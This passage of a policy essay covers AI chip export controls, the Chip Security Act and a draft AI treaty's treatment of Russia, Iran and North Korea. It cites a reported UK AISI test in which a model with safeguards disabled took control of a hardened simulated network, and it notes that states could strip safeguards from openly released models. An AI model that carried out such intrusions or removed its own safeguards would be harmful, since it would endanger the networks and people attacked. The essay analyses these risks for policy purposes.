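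Congress is close to making some kind of check compulsory. The Chip Security Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 to 0 in March 2026. In early December, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Both chambers still have to pass that bill, which they have done every year for half a century.

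It is less clear how much the act would require. Avellar and Grunewald quote wording that obliges exporters to fit chips with "mechanisms that implement location verification". ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) describes the committee's version as light regulation that does not force companies to install location tracking or a remote off-switch and accepts some of their existing security practices. If the final version follows that description, companies will report suspicious sales more often, but a B300 in Moscow may never receive a location-verification challenge.

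### When a few chips are enough

Limiting the supply of accelerators helps only if serious harm requires many of them, and recent tests of AI hacking cast doubt on that. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network built to be hard to break into, with no deliberately planted weakness. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the protected research systems in every completed run. The median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168.

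A single attack therefore needs little hardware. If renting an H100 costs about $2 an hour, $168 pays for 84 hours on one chip. At that rate, the 400 H100s planned for Iran's platform could run more than 100 such attacks a day. The true number could be higher or lower, because the $168 includes OpenAI's profit and the model may not run efficiently on H100s. But a state would clearly not need a 10-megawatt data centre.

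Running such a model takes far less computation than training it. A language model performs about two operations per parameter for each token it processes. If GPT-6.2 Astra uses a trillion parameters for each token, the 73.1 million tokens in a median run would take about 1.5 × 10^20 operations, or about 1/70,000 of the European training threshold of 10^25.

The test also made the attack easier. The researchers had turned off the models' safeguards, and no human or AI defenders responded. A setup error gave the models more access to the internal network than intended, although they had no passwords. The network was small, had no real users and lacked some of Windows' usual protection. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* quotes the institute's warning that a real attacker would also have to get in and then avoid or outpace any security team.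 The result shows that a lack of computing power would not stop Iran from breaking into a well-defended bank, though it does not show that Iran could do so for $168.

The best reply is that Iran doesn't have the model. An older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every attempt at Zero Energy, so the ability is new, and it has so far come from a company with far more computing power than any of these states. Russia's smuggled chips probably amount to less than 2% of what OpenAI had in 2025. To get a comparable model soon, a state would have to steal one, wait for somebody to release one, or use one through an account that the provider can monitor and close. On this view, governments should concentrate on the few companies that train the most capable models and on the security of their data centres.

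That reply is convincing today but may not be for long. The institute expects that openly released models could have comparable hacking abilities in 2027, according to Fakti's *OpenAI model solves Britain's toughest cyber test*. If a developer publishes such a model, Russia, Iran and North Korea can download it the same day and remove its safeguards. Limits on chips would then affect how many copies they could run, and perhaps how quickly they could adapt the model to a new purpose, but not whether they had it. The three states would still depend on foreign suppliers, but for models instead of chips, because companies in China or the United States would decide whether to publish them.

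According to the commentary on the draft treaty, better algorithms have cut the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a model that takes 10,000 H100s to train today would take about 1,100 in two years and fewer than 400 in three. A project that satellites can reliably find today would then fit on the platform that Iran planned for 2026. Old chips would also become more useful. Two years from now, the owner of 10,000 H100s could train a model that would take 90,000 today, without buying any more chips.

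AI that is three years behind might no longer be impressive, and defenders would have better AI. This helps a great deal against hacking, because organisations can use the newest models to find and fix their own weaknesses first. It helps less against dangers that have no good defence, such as some biological weapons.

To counter this trend, the draft treaty restricts research into more efficient training, training across scattered clusters, and new ways of making AI chips, and it bans training runs above 10^24 operations. But these rules would not bind a state that hadn't signed. With 400 H100s, Iran could reach 10^24 operations in about ten weeks. If the trend went far enough, consumer computers would become dangerous, and according to the commentary, probably no one could monitor those even in countries that had signed.

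### Does an agreement need them as members?

According to Baker, each country outside an AI agreement must be too cautious to do what the agreement forbids, too far behind to do it, deterred from doing it, or otherwise blocked. Russia, Iran and North Korea are behind, and export controls partly block them. Nothing suggests that they are especially cautious. An agreement could therefore leave them out for as long as they stayed behind. How long that lasts depends on how fast the computing power needed falls and how firmly China limits its sales.

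The draft treaty takes roughly this approach. It puts the United States and China in charge, each with a veto, on the assumption that most other countries will follow. Members would normally refuse to sell accelerators or chipmaking equipment to a non-member. Researchers from that country could still rent accelerators in member countries, where inspectors would monitor the work, although members could ban such rentals too. If a country outside the agreement seemed to be developing superintelligence, members could impose sanctions and then, as a last resort, sabotage or attack its data centres.

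That last threat would be much more credible against Iran than against Russia or North Korea. The commentary's modern examples are the Stuxnet cyberattack on Iran's uranium centrifuges and the Israeli and American air strikes on its nuclear sites in June 2025. The April 2026 attack that damaged the site housing Iran's AI platform makes the threat to Iran even more credible. Russia and North Korea have nuclear weapons, and any government would be very reluctant to bomb a Russian data centre. Against these two countries, members would mostly have to rely on intercepting shipments and on cyberattacks.

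There is more reason to want Russia in the agreement. According to the commentary, Russia and the other permanent members of the UN Security Council will join only if the agreement serves their own security and economic interests. Membership would be valuable to Russia because members could normally buy accelerators from one another. In return, Russia would have 120 days to register every cluster larger than 16 H100s and move it into a declared facility open to inspectors. That would bring chips already in Russia under some control, which no supplier can do from outside.

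The other side would also have to make large concessions. The United States would have to relax sanctions that it imposed because of the war in Ukraine, and Russia would legally acquire many more accelerators than smugglers have brought it. Russia would keep them if it later left the agreement. The draft treaty has stricter rules for chipmaking equipment, which members could sell to one another only if both Washington and Beijing approved. Offering the same terms to Iran, and especially to North Korea, looks worse. Both have few accelerators to inspect, and North Korea has already left one such treaty.

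Recent diplomacy gives some idea of what Russia wants. In May 2026, Putin and Xi signed a joint declaration backing China's proposal for a global AI governance body, Tom's Hardware reports. According to Asia Society, they promised to cooperate on both the military uses and the governance of AI. Digital Watch's *Russia–China Summit signals deepening cooperation across AI, industry, and digital economy* (2026) describes a shared position that AI should serve universal development instead of narrow national interests.

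Russia became one of the 29 founding members of the World AI Cooperation Organization in July, according to The Straits Times' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Iran's ambassador to China signed the agreement two weeks later, Fudan University (2026) reports. The organisation has its headquarters in Shanghai, and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. Its declared aims of cooperation and governance fall far short of counting accelerators, but it gives China a forum in which Russia and Iran have already agreed to discuss rules for AI.

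The organisation could also make a strict agreement harder to reach. China presents itself there as a partner to countries that want more access to AI, and denying chips to two members would undermine that claim. Meanwhile, Xi and the US president agreed in May to start an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*. If that dialogue ever turned to limits on chips, China would have to decide whether its promises to Russia included supplying accelerators, and the declaration may be vague enough for China to decide that they did not.

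Russia's consent could eventually matter more because of its own factories. The draft treaty counts only chips made at 28 nm or finer as AI chips, which would exclude accelerators from NM-Tech's 90 nm line but include chips from the 28 nm plant the company is building. That plant still needs foreign machines, parts and materials, and it would probably stall if China refused to supply them, whether or not Russia had signed an agreement. If China supplied them before an agreement took effect, Russia would have a working fab that members could watch from space but could not inspect without its permission.
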